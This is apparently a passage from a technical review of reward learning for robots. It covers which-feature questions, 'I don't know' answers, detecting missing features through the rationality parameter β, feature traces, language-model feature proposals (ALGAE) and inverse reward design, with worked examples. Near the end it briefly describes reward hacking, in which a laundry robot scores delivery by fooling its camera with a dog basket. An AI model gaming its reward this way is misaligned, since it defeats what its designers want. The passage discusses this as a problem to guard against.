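To simulate drivers who make mistakes, Basu and colleagues estimated β from a pilot study with a few people. The average βc was 1.6 when people only compared trajectories and 5.65 when they also answered which-feature questions. The difference surprised the researchers, and most participants felt the extra question made them better at comparing.

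The pilot doesn't show that asking for a reason makes people more accurate, because the two methods chose different pairs. The richer method picked pairs with small differences in very few features, which may be easier to compare. Also, β measures accuracy relative to the size of the reward difference. A person who is right 83% of the time has a β of 1.6 if the trajectories typically differ by 1 unit of reward, and 5.65 if they differ by 0.28. So people could have made the same number of mistakes with both methods. Showing the same pairs with and without the which-feature question would have distinguished these explanations.

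The which-feature questions also did better in the simulations with mistakes, but these simulations used different values of βc for the two methods, so the error-free simulations are cleaner evidence. In another test, the software assumed a βf of 2.5 while the simulated drivers named features more or less accurately than that value implies. Performance ranged from about as good as comparisons alone, when drivers named features at random, to the error-free result. A wrong estimate of βf therefore did little harm, at least when the mistakes were random. The test did not cover systematic mistakes, such as a driver always naming speed because it is easy to notice.

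Ten students with at least a year of driving experience then tried both methods, answering 20 questions with each. The software learned one reward function from each method and computed the best trajectory under each in ten new environments. The students chose the trajectory from the method that also asked about features 74% of the time, and rated it higher for safety and efficiency. This is a good result for such a small study, though that method could collect up to 40 answers from its 20 questions, while comparisons alone gave 20. The second answer probably takes little extra effort, since people have to watch both trajectories anyway.

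### "I don't know"

The students could also decline to name a feature, in which case the software used only their answer to the comparison. Basu and colleagues had tested this option in simulation, where a driver said "I don't know" if all seven features were about equally likely to be her answer (each probability within 0.066 of one seventh).

They then tried to improve the method by telling the software when to expect "I don't know", so that it could avoid wasting questions. The results got much worse:

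| Simulated condition, after 40 questions | Probability of the true reward |
|---|---|
| Driver must always name a feature | 0.012 |
| Driver may say "I don't know" | 0.016 |
| Driver may say it, and the software expects it | 0.003 |

The total probability of rewards close to the true one was 0.6 in the first condition and 0.8 in the second, but only 0.23 in the third. Basu and colleagues compare this last result to asking no which-feature questions.

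It makes sense that the second row improves on the first, since drivers skip the questions they would otherwise answer almost at random. The gain should be small, though, because software with an accurate model of their mistakes already gives such answers very little weight. These figures are averages over 100 runs with a single true reward, and other rewards might give different results. Skipping probably helps real people more, because their mistakes don't follow the formula as closely.

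The drop in the third row is harder to explain. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal interacts badly with the model of skipping. The flaw that Bıyık and colleagues later proved doesn't explain the drop in its strict form, because it should have had the opposite effect. A driver who sees two identical trajectories will always skip the which-feature part. Software that models this scores the pair on the comparison alone, so the pair's score falls from 0.93 to 0.5. Modelling "I don't know" should therefore have made the car less likely to ask useless questions.

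A near-tie can still get through, though. Suppose there are only two features, and the software is considering two possible true rewards. A driver then skips if the chance that she names the first feature is between 0.434 and 0.566. In each of these questions, the comparison itself is a toss-up:

| Question | Chance of naming the first feature, under each reward | Score if skipping is ignored | Score if skipping is modelled |
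|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Near-tie | 0.57 and 0.57 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Useful question | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.740 | 0.740 |

Only the third question can distinguish the two rewards, but it never gets the highest score. If the software doesn't model skipping, it asks about the tie and the driver says "I don't know". If it does, it asks about the near-tie and gets an uninformative answer. This flaw can explain why modeling skipping didn't improve the results, but not why they got worse, since the software learns nothing about the features in either case.

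The software also learned nothing when a driver said "I don't know". Under the model, only some reward functions lead to that answer, so the software should have ruled out the others. Bıyık and colleagues added "About Equal" as a third answer to the comparison, and their software learns from it as it does from any other answer. In their model, this answer becomes gradually more likely as the options get closer in reward. With this answer available, volume removal performed better than without it, partly because a pair of identical trajectories no longer gets the top score. Modelling indecision is therefore not harmful in itself. Basu and colleagues mention information gain as an alternative but tested only volume removal, so it remains unclear how much of the drop was due to the selection rule.

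### How well people pick out the right features

Questions about features come from text classification, where a system learns to sort documents into categories. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, had people label documents and also mark which words would help to identify a category. They compared the marked words with the 20 most informative ones according to the full set of labelled documents. On average, 58% of the marked words were in the top 20, and people found 65% of the top 20. For a classifier trained on 50 documents, the figures were 35% and 38%. People took an average of 2.8 seconds to mark a word and 14.3 seconds to label a document.

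One participant had trouble telling articles about company earnings from articles about acquisitions, but she still found 14 of the 20 useful words for earnings. People can apparently recognise what matters even when they are bad at judging whole cases. The study also shows why "don't know" needs to be a separate answer from "not relevant". The form had a single option for both, and a participant rejected the word "ct" because she didn't realise it stood for cents.

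Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) brought these questions to robots in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*. For example, a robot learning to pour water could ask whether its height matters at the start. They noted that some features are hard to put into words, such as orientation around one axis of an external coordinate frame, and suggested that the robot could show which feature it means by moving back and forth along that feature alone.

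A year later, *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) studied which questions people ask when they are learning a task. Twelve people watched videos of simple tasks, then asked roughly 41 questions each before and while doing the tasks. Of these, 82% were about features, such as whether the circle on top has to be green. In a second experiment, 18 people taught a robot that asked scripted questions. Thirteen thought its feature questions were the smartest, but only five found them the easiest to answer. Ten found it easiest when the robot performed a movement and asked whether it was right. Some participants had trouble understanding the feature questions, and an experimenter had to repeat them.

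In these studies people said what matters for a task in general, whereas Basu's drivers had to explain one of their own choices. The rental-home study by Morris and colleagues is closer to Basu's, and its participants reported their own weights fairly accurately. But people can't answer accurately if the deciding feature isn't on the list. A person who disliked how close the car came to a cyclist would have to pick "distance to other cars" or skip the question.

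### Learning from the features a person leaves out

Someone who says she chose a mushroom for its colour and shape implies that its weight didn't matter. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use this implication in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* to learn more from each answer. Their method differs from Basu's in two ways. First, they ask people to compare each feature separately ("Do you prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B?") and train the reward function to predict both the overall choices and the single-feature choices, which they weight equally in their experiments. Second, they ask people to describe in their own words which features were important, and treat every feature left out as irrelevant to that choice.

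The software then creates extra training data by swapping the values of the irrelevant features. Suppose the laundry robot's owner prefers the route with 9 steps and no rug steps to the one with 6 steps and 4 rug steps, and mentions only the rug. The software adds an invented comparison in which she prefers 6 steps and no rug steps to 9 steps and 4 rug steps. The more features she leaves out, the more such comparisons it can create.

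The invented comparison is correct here, but the two comparisons together teach the robot something false. The preferred route has 3 more steps in one and 3 fewer in the other, so the best fit to both gives steps a weight of zero. The robot would then take a detour of any length to avoid a single step on the rug, when the owner only meant that the rug mattered most. Basu's question asks for the *most* responsible feature, so its answers would be unsafe to use in this way. Peng and colleagues ask for all the important features, but people may well mention only the main one.

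Some invented comparisons can also be wrong. If the feature she mentions contributes 6 units of reward to her choice and two others contribute 4 each, swapping both of the others gives 6 − 8 = −2, so she would prefer the opposite of what the software assumes. Raghavan and colleagues were more cautious with unmarked words. They expected people to miss some relevant words, so they multiplied the values of the marked words by ten and left the rest unchanged.

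In simulations with mushrooms that had six features, Peng and colleagues' full method needed fewer comparisons than the alternatives to learn an accurate reward function. Its advantage was largest when few features mattered, which would make sense if most of the gain comes from ruling features out. They also tested the method with descriptions that real people wrote about flights, such as a wish for the fewest stops, and used GPT-4 to identify which of eight features each description mentioned. The method again learned faster than comparisons alone.

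In the user study, 36 people each answered 30 questions about pairs of mushrooms. One group of twelve only compared mushrooms, a second group also compared their features, and a third did both and added descriptions. The third group's answers produced the most accurate reward functions. However, Peng and colleagues gave the participants reward functions to apply and trained them to calculate scores. The study therefore shows that people can report which features matter in a formula in front of them, which is easier than explaining their own taste.

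The second group took longer than the first and found the task harder and more frustrating. The third group showed no significant difference from the first, even though it had the most to do. Peng and colleagues suggest that descriptions feel more natural than going through every feature, but each group had twelve different people, so the result could also be due to chance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping features is difficult in some settings. For example, it is hard to swap the toxicity of two texts and leave everything else unchanged.

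### Telling people which feature to look at

A robot can also name the features a person should focus on. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with demonstrations and assumes that people can't attend to everything while giving them. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee might keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from a person. The robot looks for features that were handled inconsistently in the demonstrations, as distance from a person was here. It discards what it inferred about the weights of these features and keeps what it learned about the features people handled well. A language model judges which features are irrelevant, and the robot assumes that their weights are close to zero. The robot then shows the person pairs of trajectories and asks them to focus on the features it is still unsure about.

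The observation model has a separate β for each feature. If the robot asks the person to focus on certain features, it sets β to zero for all the others, as if they had no influence on her choice. In simulations with few questions, the corrected starting beliefs gave results up to 30.8% better than the standard method. In a user study, the corrected beliefs and the request to focus each improved the learned reward significantly, and each made the other more effective.

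Focusing on a single feature hides trade-offs. Suppose the laundry robot asks its owner to think only about the rug. With β = 1, she chooses the route around it with a probability of nearly 1 if her rug weight is −2, and 0.88 if it is −0.5. Her answer shows that she dislikes having the robot on the rug, but not how many extra steps she would accept to avoid it. If she also considered the steps, the probabilities would be 0.99 and 0.27, and the same answer would favour −2 over −0.5 by 3.7 to 1.

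The robot can also draw the wrong conclusion if she ignores the request. If her rug weight is −0.5, she might choose the direct route because it is three steps shorter. The robot would attribute this choice to the rug and consider a weight of +0.5 more than seven times as likely as −0.5.

People seem to follow such requests. In the user study of *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants who learned which feature the robot didn't understand concentrated on it in their demonstrations and became less careful about the others. This makes a demonstration less reliable as evidence about the other features, but Merker and colleagues assume that people focus this way when they make comparisons.

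## Teaching the system a feature it lacks

Every method so far assumes that what the person cares about is on the robot's list of features. If it isn't, further answers can make the robot more confident without making it more accurate.

Suppose the owner of the laundry robot lends it to her sister, who doesn't mind the robot on her rug. However, the rug lies beside a glass cabinet, and a route past the cabinet reduces her reward by 8 units. The robot has no feature for cabinets. Both routes deliver the laundry, so the robot can only tell them apart by steps and rug steps.

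| Route | Steps | Rug steps | Passes the cabinet | Sister's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 6 | 4 | yes | 20 − 6 − 8 = 6 |
| Round the rug | 9 | 0 | no | 20 − 9 = 11 |

She tells the robot to go round the rug. The software has two candidate rug weights, −2 and 0, which start out equally likely, and it assumes β = 1. Her first answer raises the probability of −2 to 95%, and her second raises it to 99.8%. She then moves the cabinet to the other side of the room, onto the longer path. The robot still goes round the rug, which gives a true reward of 20 − 9 − 8 = 3, whereas crossing it would give 14.

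Other questions don't help much. She can only answer a which-feature question by blaming the rug, or decline to answer. If the robot asks for the rug weight directly, she truthfully says zero. The robot then drives straight past the cabinet when it is in its first position, for a regret of 5.

### Noticing that no weights fit

Keeping a probability for each possible reward function doesn't solve this. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that such methods infer which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. It proposes that the robot estimate β together with the weights. If people's actions look almost random whatever the weights, the robot probably lacks a feature.

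For example, the sister says "round" while the cabinet is beside the rug and "across" after she has moved it. To the software, these are opposite answers to the same question:

| Rug weight | β | Probability of the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.045 |
| −2 or 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the four combinations of weight and β start out equally likely, the probability that β is 0 rises to 91%, and to 98% after two answers of each kind. The two rug weights remain equally likely when β is 0, so the software has learned almost nothing about the rug, but it has detected that something is wrong. With β fixed at 1, the same four answers would give a 98% probability that she doesn't mind the rug. This happens to be true, but the robot would still drive past the cabinet.

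Bobu and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that carried a cup and had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. They simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, and the robot inferred the right weights and the highest available β. A real person's less steady demonstration gave the same weights but a lower β. When the simulated demonstrator instead kept the cup away from a person's body, which none of the robot's features measured, the robot spread its probabilities over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

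People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. The robot then has to estimate β quickly, so it compares the push with the weakest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ × (strength of actual push² − strength of weakest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ measures how much people dislike effort. If someone pushes with a strength of 5 when 4.9 would have been enough, the difference in the brackets is 0.99. If 1 would have been enough, the difference is 24, the estimate of β is about 24 times lower, and most of the effort probably went into something the robot doesn't measure.

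In one example, the robot's only relevant feature was distance from the table, and a person kept turning the cup upright. With a fixed β, the robot changed the weight it gave to that distance and began to move erratically. With an estimated β, it scaled down each change according to how likely its features were to explain the push. This prevented most of the false learning, but the robot still didn't learn to keep the cup upright.

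A low β can also mean that the person is clumsy or distracted. The opposite mistake is more worrying. The robot may lack the right feature but still explain the person's input well with a wrong one. If the sister never moves her cabinet, all her answers fit a rug weight of −2 and β stays high. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as robots consider more kinds of reward function, since a larger set is more likely to contain a false explanation. The only remedy they see is to get much more input from the person, until no single explanation fits all of it.

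### Showing the feature by moving the robot

When β falls below a threshold, the robot can stop, ignore the person's input, or ask her to teach it a new feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced a method for the last option. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended it to robots that start with no features.

The person teaches the robot a feature by giving it *feature traces*. A feature trace is a movement that starts where the feature is strongest and ends where it is weakest, with the feature weakening along the way. To teach closeness to a laptop, she places the robot's hand above the laptop and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from different heights. Giving the robot a number for the feature in each position would take a great many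 numbers, and people are unreliable at supplying them.

A neural network then learns to give each state s a feature value φ(s). The earlier of any two states on a trace should have the higher value, and the network's probability for this order has the same form as the model for comparisons:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Suppose the sister teaches closeness to her cabinet. If the network currently gives 1.0 to touching the cabinet and 1.5 to standing half a metre away, it assigns the correct order a probability of only 0.38. Training raises the first value and lowers the second. The traces in the experiments averaged 31 states, and a trace of that length contains 465 ordered pairs. These pairs are much less informative than 465 separate answers because they all come from one movement.

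The order alone would allow one trace to run from 9 down to 5 and another from 3 down to 0. The training therefore includes a second term, which pushes the network towards a probability of 0.5 whenever it compares the starts of two traces, or their ends, so that all traces start at about the same high value and finish at about the same low one. A person who wants to start a trace halfway can indicate that with a percentage.

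The robot gives the new feature a weight of zero and returns to the correction it couldn't explain. It changes the weight according to how much the correction changed the feature, then plans a new trajectory. If the sister had pushed the robot away from the cabinet, closeness to the cabinet would now get a negative weight. The robot changes only the weight of the feature that the correction affected most, because people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. But it doesn't revisit earlier input, so a rug weight it had already learned by mistake would stay wrong.

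If a robot has no features, a person must give it traces for each one it needs to learn. The person then demonstrates the whole task a few times, and the robot uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the features' weights.

### How well people taught features

Bobu and colleagues first gave the traces on a real arm with seven joints, without recruiting other people. They taught six features and compared the learned values with the true ones in 10,000 random states, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to learn distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. A feature that penalised passing between two objects needed more, and even with ten traces the network learned only its general shape.

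The network also learned accidental correlations. A full description of the arm and the objects had 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and the researchers cut the description to 36. Training on positions and orientations together was still difficult, so they reported results for networks that used one or the other.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught features in a simulator, dragging the arm with a mouse because the pandemic ruled out an in-person study. After practising on one feature, they gave ten traces each for distance from the table, closeness to a laptop, and closeness to a person, which counted for more in front of the person than at the side. The features they taught were far better than untrained networks. They were somewhat less accurate than the researchers' own features, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Several participants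 said they knew what they wanted to show but struggled to do it with a mouse.

The more important test is whether the features lead to a better reward function. Bobu and colleagues compared their method with a neural network that learned the whole reward directly from demonstrations. They gave the network more data. For example, when the true reward had three features, the network got 30 demonstrations, while their method got three demonstrations and ten traces per feature.

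| Features the robot lacked | Who taught them | Accuracy compared with learning the reward in one piece |
|---|---|---|
| One, with the others known | Researchers | Better with any amount of data |
| One, with the others known | Study participants | Better |
| All (one to three) | Researchers | Better overall, but similar for one simple feature with enough data |
| All (one to three) | Study participants | No reliable difference |

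The last row is the hardest case, since the reward adds up the errors of several badly taught features. Bobu and colleagues advise caution about this row, because the rival network learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm while the participants had only a mouse. But the participants had expert help too, since researchers supplied the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights in both conditions where participants taught the features. So the study supports asking people for a single missing feature, but gives much weaker support to having them build a reward function from scratch.

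The participants also taught features that the researchers had described to them, so the study did not test whether someone like the sister would realise that the cabinet is what bothers her. Bobu and colleagues add that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to show by moving an arm, and that hard limits may be cumbersome to teach because they don't weaken gradually.

A system can also learn features from comparisons. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) uses them to learn both the features and their weights. People don't have to give traces, but a comparison doesn't isolate a single feature.

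### Letting a language model name the feature

A person who sees the robot drive past a glass cabinet can usually guess what is wrong. Language models have absorbed a lot of the same common sense. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024) used them to pick out the parts of a scene that matter when a robot learns a skill. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use them to find features that are missing from a reward function. Their method, ALGAE, repeats four steps:

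1. The robot computes the best trajectory under its current reward function.
2. A language model receives this trajectory, the person's demonstration and a description of the scene. It names one feature that explains what the demonstration did better.
3. The model writes code that computes the feature from the robot's data.
4. The robot learns new weights from the demonstrations and checks whether its trajectory now matches them. If it doesn't, the robot starts again.

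The contrast in the second step keeps the list of features short. When Peng and colleagues gave the model only the task and the scene and asked for all the relevant features at once, it proposed many irrelevant ones.

They tested ALGAE with GPT-4o in small grid worlds and on a simulated arm that carried coffee. The table gives results for scenes in which the relevant object had moved since the demonstration. A score of 1 means the best possible trajectory, and 0 means the worst.

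| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists all features at once | Model also sets the weights | Learning from raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove (grid world) | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Distance from laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Cup upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Distance from person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

ALGAE did very well in the grid worlds and with the laptop. Peng and colleagues report that it beat the alternatives on every feature, but for distance from a person it only tied with the model that also set the weights. When the goal had moved instead, the scores for that feature were 0.66 and 0.67. Each average comes from only three runs, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

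They also tried ALGAE on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using three demonstrations per task. In one task, Spot had to carry a wet rag without passing over a textbook. ALGAE beat the model that wrote the whole reward by a wider margin than in simulation, apparently because a cluttered room has more irrelevant objects for a model to include.

The tests made the guessing easier than it would be in most homes. For the arm, the scene description listed only a person, a laptop and the height of the tabletop, along with the details that the cup was fragile and might slip. In the sister's living room, her route avoids both the rug and the glass cabinet, and a single contrast can't show which of them matters. The model would have to choose based on what people usually care about, and either would be a reasonable guess.

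In the fourth step, the simulations also used information that a real robot would lack. They decided whether the robot's trajectory matched the demonstration by comparing the two on the true features, including any that the robot hadn't found yet. A robot that compared them only on its own features could stop looking for new ones too early. With the rug on its list, for example, it would take the same route as the sister and have no reason to look further. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person should judge the behaviour instead.

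The scores in the table measure the robot's behaviour, which can be good even when the proposed feature differs from what the person meant. Researchers could test the match by showing people the model's description of the feature, then moving the objects around and asking which routes the feature should rule out. The sister could reject "avoids the rug" immediately, even if she would never have thought to mention the cabinet. Bobu and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for features learned from traces. The robot would show the person the feature, or some behaviour that results from it, and the person would decide whether to accept the feature.

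### What people never name or show

These methods only require a person to react when the robot does something she dislikes and then explain that one case. She doesn't have to name or show everything she cares about, which nobody can do. If she can't name the feature behind her reaction, a language model can suggest a name. Even if neither she nor the model can name it, a low β indicates that the robot has misunderstood her, and it can stop or fall back on its earlier estimate of what she wants.

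This works well for preferences that come up often, when violating them once does little harm. It works much less well for a vase, because the sister may not see the problem until the robot has broken it. A language model could propose features before anything goes wrong, but without a contrast to narrow its suggestions, it goes back to listing many irrelevant ones. ALGAE also works only where the model's common sense agrees with the person's wishes, so it is least useful for unusual preferences.

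All of these methods also require that the missing feature affected something the person did. The cabinet changed the sister's choices, but in a home without one, β would have stayed high and no demonstration would have differed from the robot's own plan. If the robot later encountered a cabinet, it would need some other reason to be careful.

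## Inverse reward design: inferring the true reward from a written one

In *Inverse reward design* (IRD), a robot treats its written reward function as evidence only about the situations the designer had in mind. From that function and the environment she wrote it for, the robot calculates how probable each possible true reward is. This can give it a reason to be careful with a glass cabinet even if it has never encountered one.

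### From limited agents to limited designers

Inverse reward design grew out of research on which reward function to give an agent with limited abilities. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treats this as a search problem. The problem consists of an agent, the reward functions it could have, a range of environments, and a fitness function that scores everything the agent does in an environment. The *optimal reward function* is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it.

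In one of their experiments, Singh and colleagues simulated an animal living on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the animal could not eat while it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.01 for being hungry and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst. Rewards that made water too attractive did badly because the animal didn't eat often enough.

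In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked whether an agent's goals should be the same as its designer's. In their example, the designer wants a bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square and doesn't remember where it has looked.

| Bird | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating worms | 0.000009 |
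| Moves at random | 0.006 |
| Also rewarded for actions it hasn't taken recently | 0.075 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 0.115 |

The bird did far worse with the designer's own reward function than it did by moving at random. In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a few steps ahead. The extra reward helped there too, until the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward that differs from its designer's.

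In a follow-up, Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, write the problem as

θ* = the θ that maximises E[designer's average reward, when the agent pursues R(·; θ)]

The designer's own reward is fixed here, and she chooses the parameters θ of the reward function R that she gives to the agent.

All of this work assumes that the designer's objective is known exactly and that the agent is limited. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the structure but assumed instead that the robot plans well and that the designer may mistakenly choose a poor reward function.

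### The definitions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the designer's task a *reward design problem*. It has four parts:

- the true reward r*
- the training environment M̃, which is a Markov decision process without a reward function
- the set R̃ of proxy rewards that the designer could write
- an agent model π(ξ | r̃, M̃), which gives the probability that the robot takes trajectory ξ in the training environment if she writes the proxy r̃

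The designer has to choose a proxy from R̃ that makes the robot do well according to r*. The *inverse reward design problem* has the same parts, except that the robot sees the chosen proxy r̃ and has to infer r*. The problem also includes a set R of possible true rewards, with a prior probability for each. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states explicitly that the robot has to know which proxies the designer could have chosen, as well as the one she chose.

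Hadfield-Menell gave a practical example of this in an interview with Filan (2021). A company that makes tidying robots might build a warehouse full of mock living rooms and hire roboticists to adjust the reward function until the robot behaves well in all of them. The warehouse is the training environment. If nobody has built one, the training environment is whatever the designer imagined when writing the reward function. Similarly, a good assistant considers what situation the boss had in mind when giving instructions, because the instructions are hard to interpret without knowing that.

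The main assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better the resulting behaviour is *in the training environment*, as judged by the *true* reward. With linear rewards, let w be the true weights, w̃ the weights she writes, and φ̃ the average feature values of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. The observation model is

P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·φ̃) over every proxy she could have written, so that the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule then gives

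P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

This is the exponential formula from the earlier methods, except that the person's answer is now a whole reward function. The weights she wrote appear only through φ̃, the behaviour they led to in training, so the robot doesn't have to take them literally. If a designer gave Singh's animal a penalty for thirst, a system using IRD would not have to conclude that she cared about thirst, as long as its agent model included the animal's limitations.

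### A worked example

In the running example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. A small version of the example is simple enough to calculate by hand.

The training environment has two routes. The short one takes 4 steps, 2 of them on grass, and the long one takes 6 steps and avoids the grass. Each step adds −1 to the reward. The grass weight is either 0 or −2, and the lava weight is −10, 0 or +10. The six combinations are the possible true rewards, and each starts with a probability of one sixth. Alice can write any of the six.

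| Grass weight | Short route | Long route | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | Short |
| −2 | −4 − 4 = −8 | −6 | Long |

The lava weight makes no difference to either route, because neither crosses lava.

Alice writes a grass weight of −2 and a lava weight of 0. Suppose that the robot always takes the best route and that β = 1. Her proxy sends the robot along the long route, as do the other two proxies with a grass weight of −2. The three proxies with a grass weight of 0 send it along the short route. The probability that she writes exactly what she wrote is therefore:

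- if she dislikes grass: e⁻⁶ / (3e⁻⁶ + 3e⁻⁸) = 0.294
- if she doesn't mind grass: e⁻⁶ / (3e⁻⁶ + 3e⁻⁴) = 0.040

These figures are the same for every lava weight. Since the six rewards started out equally likely, the posterior is:

| | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −2 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.88 |
| Grass 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

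The robot is now fairly confident that Alice dislikes grass, but it has learned nothing about lava. With β = 0.5 the probability that she dislikes grass would be 0.73, and with β = 2 it would be 0.98. In both cases, each possible lava weight would still have a probability of one third.

The posterior differs from the prior only because of the constant Z(w). The long route is worth −6 under all six rewards, so the numerator is always e⁻⁶. Z(w) accounts for the other proxies Alice could have written. If she didn't mind grass, three of them would have served her better than the one she chose.

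Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a slightly different agent model, in which the designer expects the robot to choose good routes more often than bad ones, but not always. Under this model, Alice's proxy would lead the robot to take the long route 88% of the time and the short route otherwise. The choice of proxy therefore matters less to her, so the robot can infer less from it and assigns a probability of 0.82 to her disliking grass. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the model in which the agent always takes the best route.

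### What happens to the exact numbers

IRD also fails to recover the size of the grass weight. Suppose we add −20 to the list, both as a possible true weight and as one Alice could write, and she still writes −2. The posterior is now 0.10 for a weight of 0, 0.44 for −2 and 0.47 for −20, so the robot assigns slightly more probability to −20 than to the weight she wrote.

This happens because −2 and −20 both lead to the long route, so writing one is as good as writing the other. But a designer whose true weight is −20 would lose much more reward if the robot took the short route, so the model assigns a lower probability to her writing a weight that leads to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they aim to treat two reward functions as equally likely if they would produce similar behaviour in training. Their formula comes close to this here, but it favours true rewards under which a mistake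 would have lost a lot of reward.

A more varied training environment would help. Suppose Alice also tests the robot on a second map, where crossing two squares of grass saves ten steps. With a weight of −2, the robot crosses. If the true weight were −20, crossing would be 30 units worse than going round, so Alice would almost certainly not have written −2.

The same reasoning covers reward hacking. The laundry robot's designer assigned the camera all 20 points for delivery, but in training the robot would have behaved identically if she had assigned them to the radio tag or split them evenly. If those three reward functions start out equally likely, they stay equally likely, so the robot remains uncertain which sensor matters. Delivering laundry to a dog basket that looks like a hamper to the camera might be worth 20 points, 10 or none.

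The robot doesn't need a feature called "lava" either. In a harder version of the problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the terrain labels with 50 raw measurements whose typical values depended on the terrain. Many different weights on those measurements fit the grass, dirt and targets of the training map about equally well but give lava different rewards, so the robot is uncertain what lava is worth. This gives some protection when people don't think to teach the robot a feature. It doesn't work if lava gives the same measurements as dirt, and it works less well if the designer writes her reward in terms of a classifier that sorts everything into dirt, grass or target. The robot then has to find a linear function of the measurements that matches behaviour based on the classifier's labels, as well as work out how uncertain to be.

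### The parallel with language

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare IRD to *pragmatics*, the study of how people interpret a sentence in light of what the speaker could have said instead. If someone says "some of the apples are red", listeners usually conclude that not all of them are. The sentence would still be true if all were red, but a speaker who knew that would probably have said "all".

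Recent models of this kind of inference use three roles, and IRD has a counterpart for each:

| Language | Inverse reward design |
|---|---|
| A literal listener goes by the dictionary meaning | A literal robot optimises the proxy in the training environment |
| A speaker chooses words with that listener in mind | A designer chooses a proxy with that robot in mind |
| A pragmatic listener infers what the speaker meant | The IRD robot infers the true reward |

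The apple example works the same way as the grass. Suppose that "all red" and "only some red" start out equally likely. A literal listener who hears "all" knows which is true, while one who hears "some" has to guess, with a 50% chance of being right. The speaker chooses each sentence with probability proportional to this listener's chance of being right after hearing it. If only some apples are red, she always says "some". If all are red, she says "all" two thirds of the time and "some" one third. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives "only some" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

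In both cases the inference depends on the alternatives. "Some" suggests "not all" because "all" was available. Alice could have given grass a weight of 0, and the robot would then have taken the short route, so her choice of −2 suggests that she dislikes grass. Nothing she could have written about lava would have changed the robot's route in training, so what she did write doesn't show how she feels about lava.

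### Statements that made no difference in training

Suppose Alice had written a lava weight of −10 or +10 instead of 0. The robot would still have taken the long route in training, so φ̃ and the posterior would be the same. The probability that she dislikes lava would still be one third.

People test reward functions by watching what the robot does, so they find only the errors that affect its behaviour. Alice would notice and correct a missing minus sign in the grass weight, because the robot would head for the grass, but she would see nothing wrong if the sign were missing from the lava weight. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell distrusted the lava weight for a similar reason. Changing it would not have changed what the robot did, so he doesn't expect the designer to have thought very hard about it. Some of these numbers may not be anyone's choice. In the paper's story, Alice's reward function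 takes its input from a terrain detector that gives lava a meaningless label, so the reward for lava is arbitrary.

But the rule seems wrong if Alice writes −10 on purpose. She could have left the weight at zero, so the most plausible explanation is that she thought of lava and wants the robot to stay off it. Here the parallel with language counts against the rule, because listeners usually assume that a speaker who adds an unnecessary detail has a reason for it. IRD leaves this out because it assumes the designer cares only about what the robot does in training and isn't trying to tell it anything about other places. It therefore treats her choice among proxies that produce the same training behaviour as random.

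A different observation model could make use of the remark. For example, assume that half of all designers think about lava and write down their true weight, while the rest leave it at the default of zero. The grass inference can stay as it was. Then:

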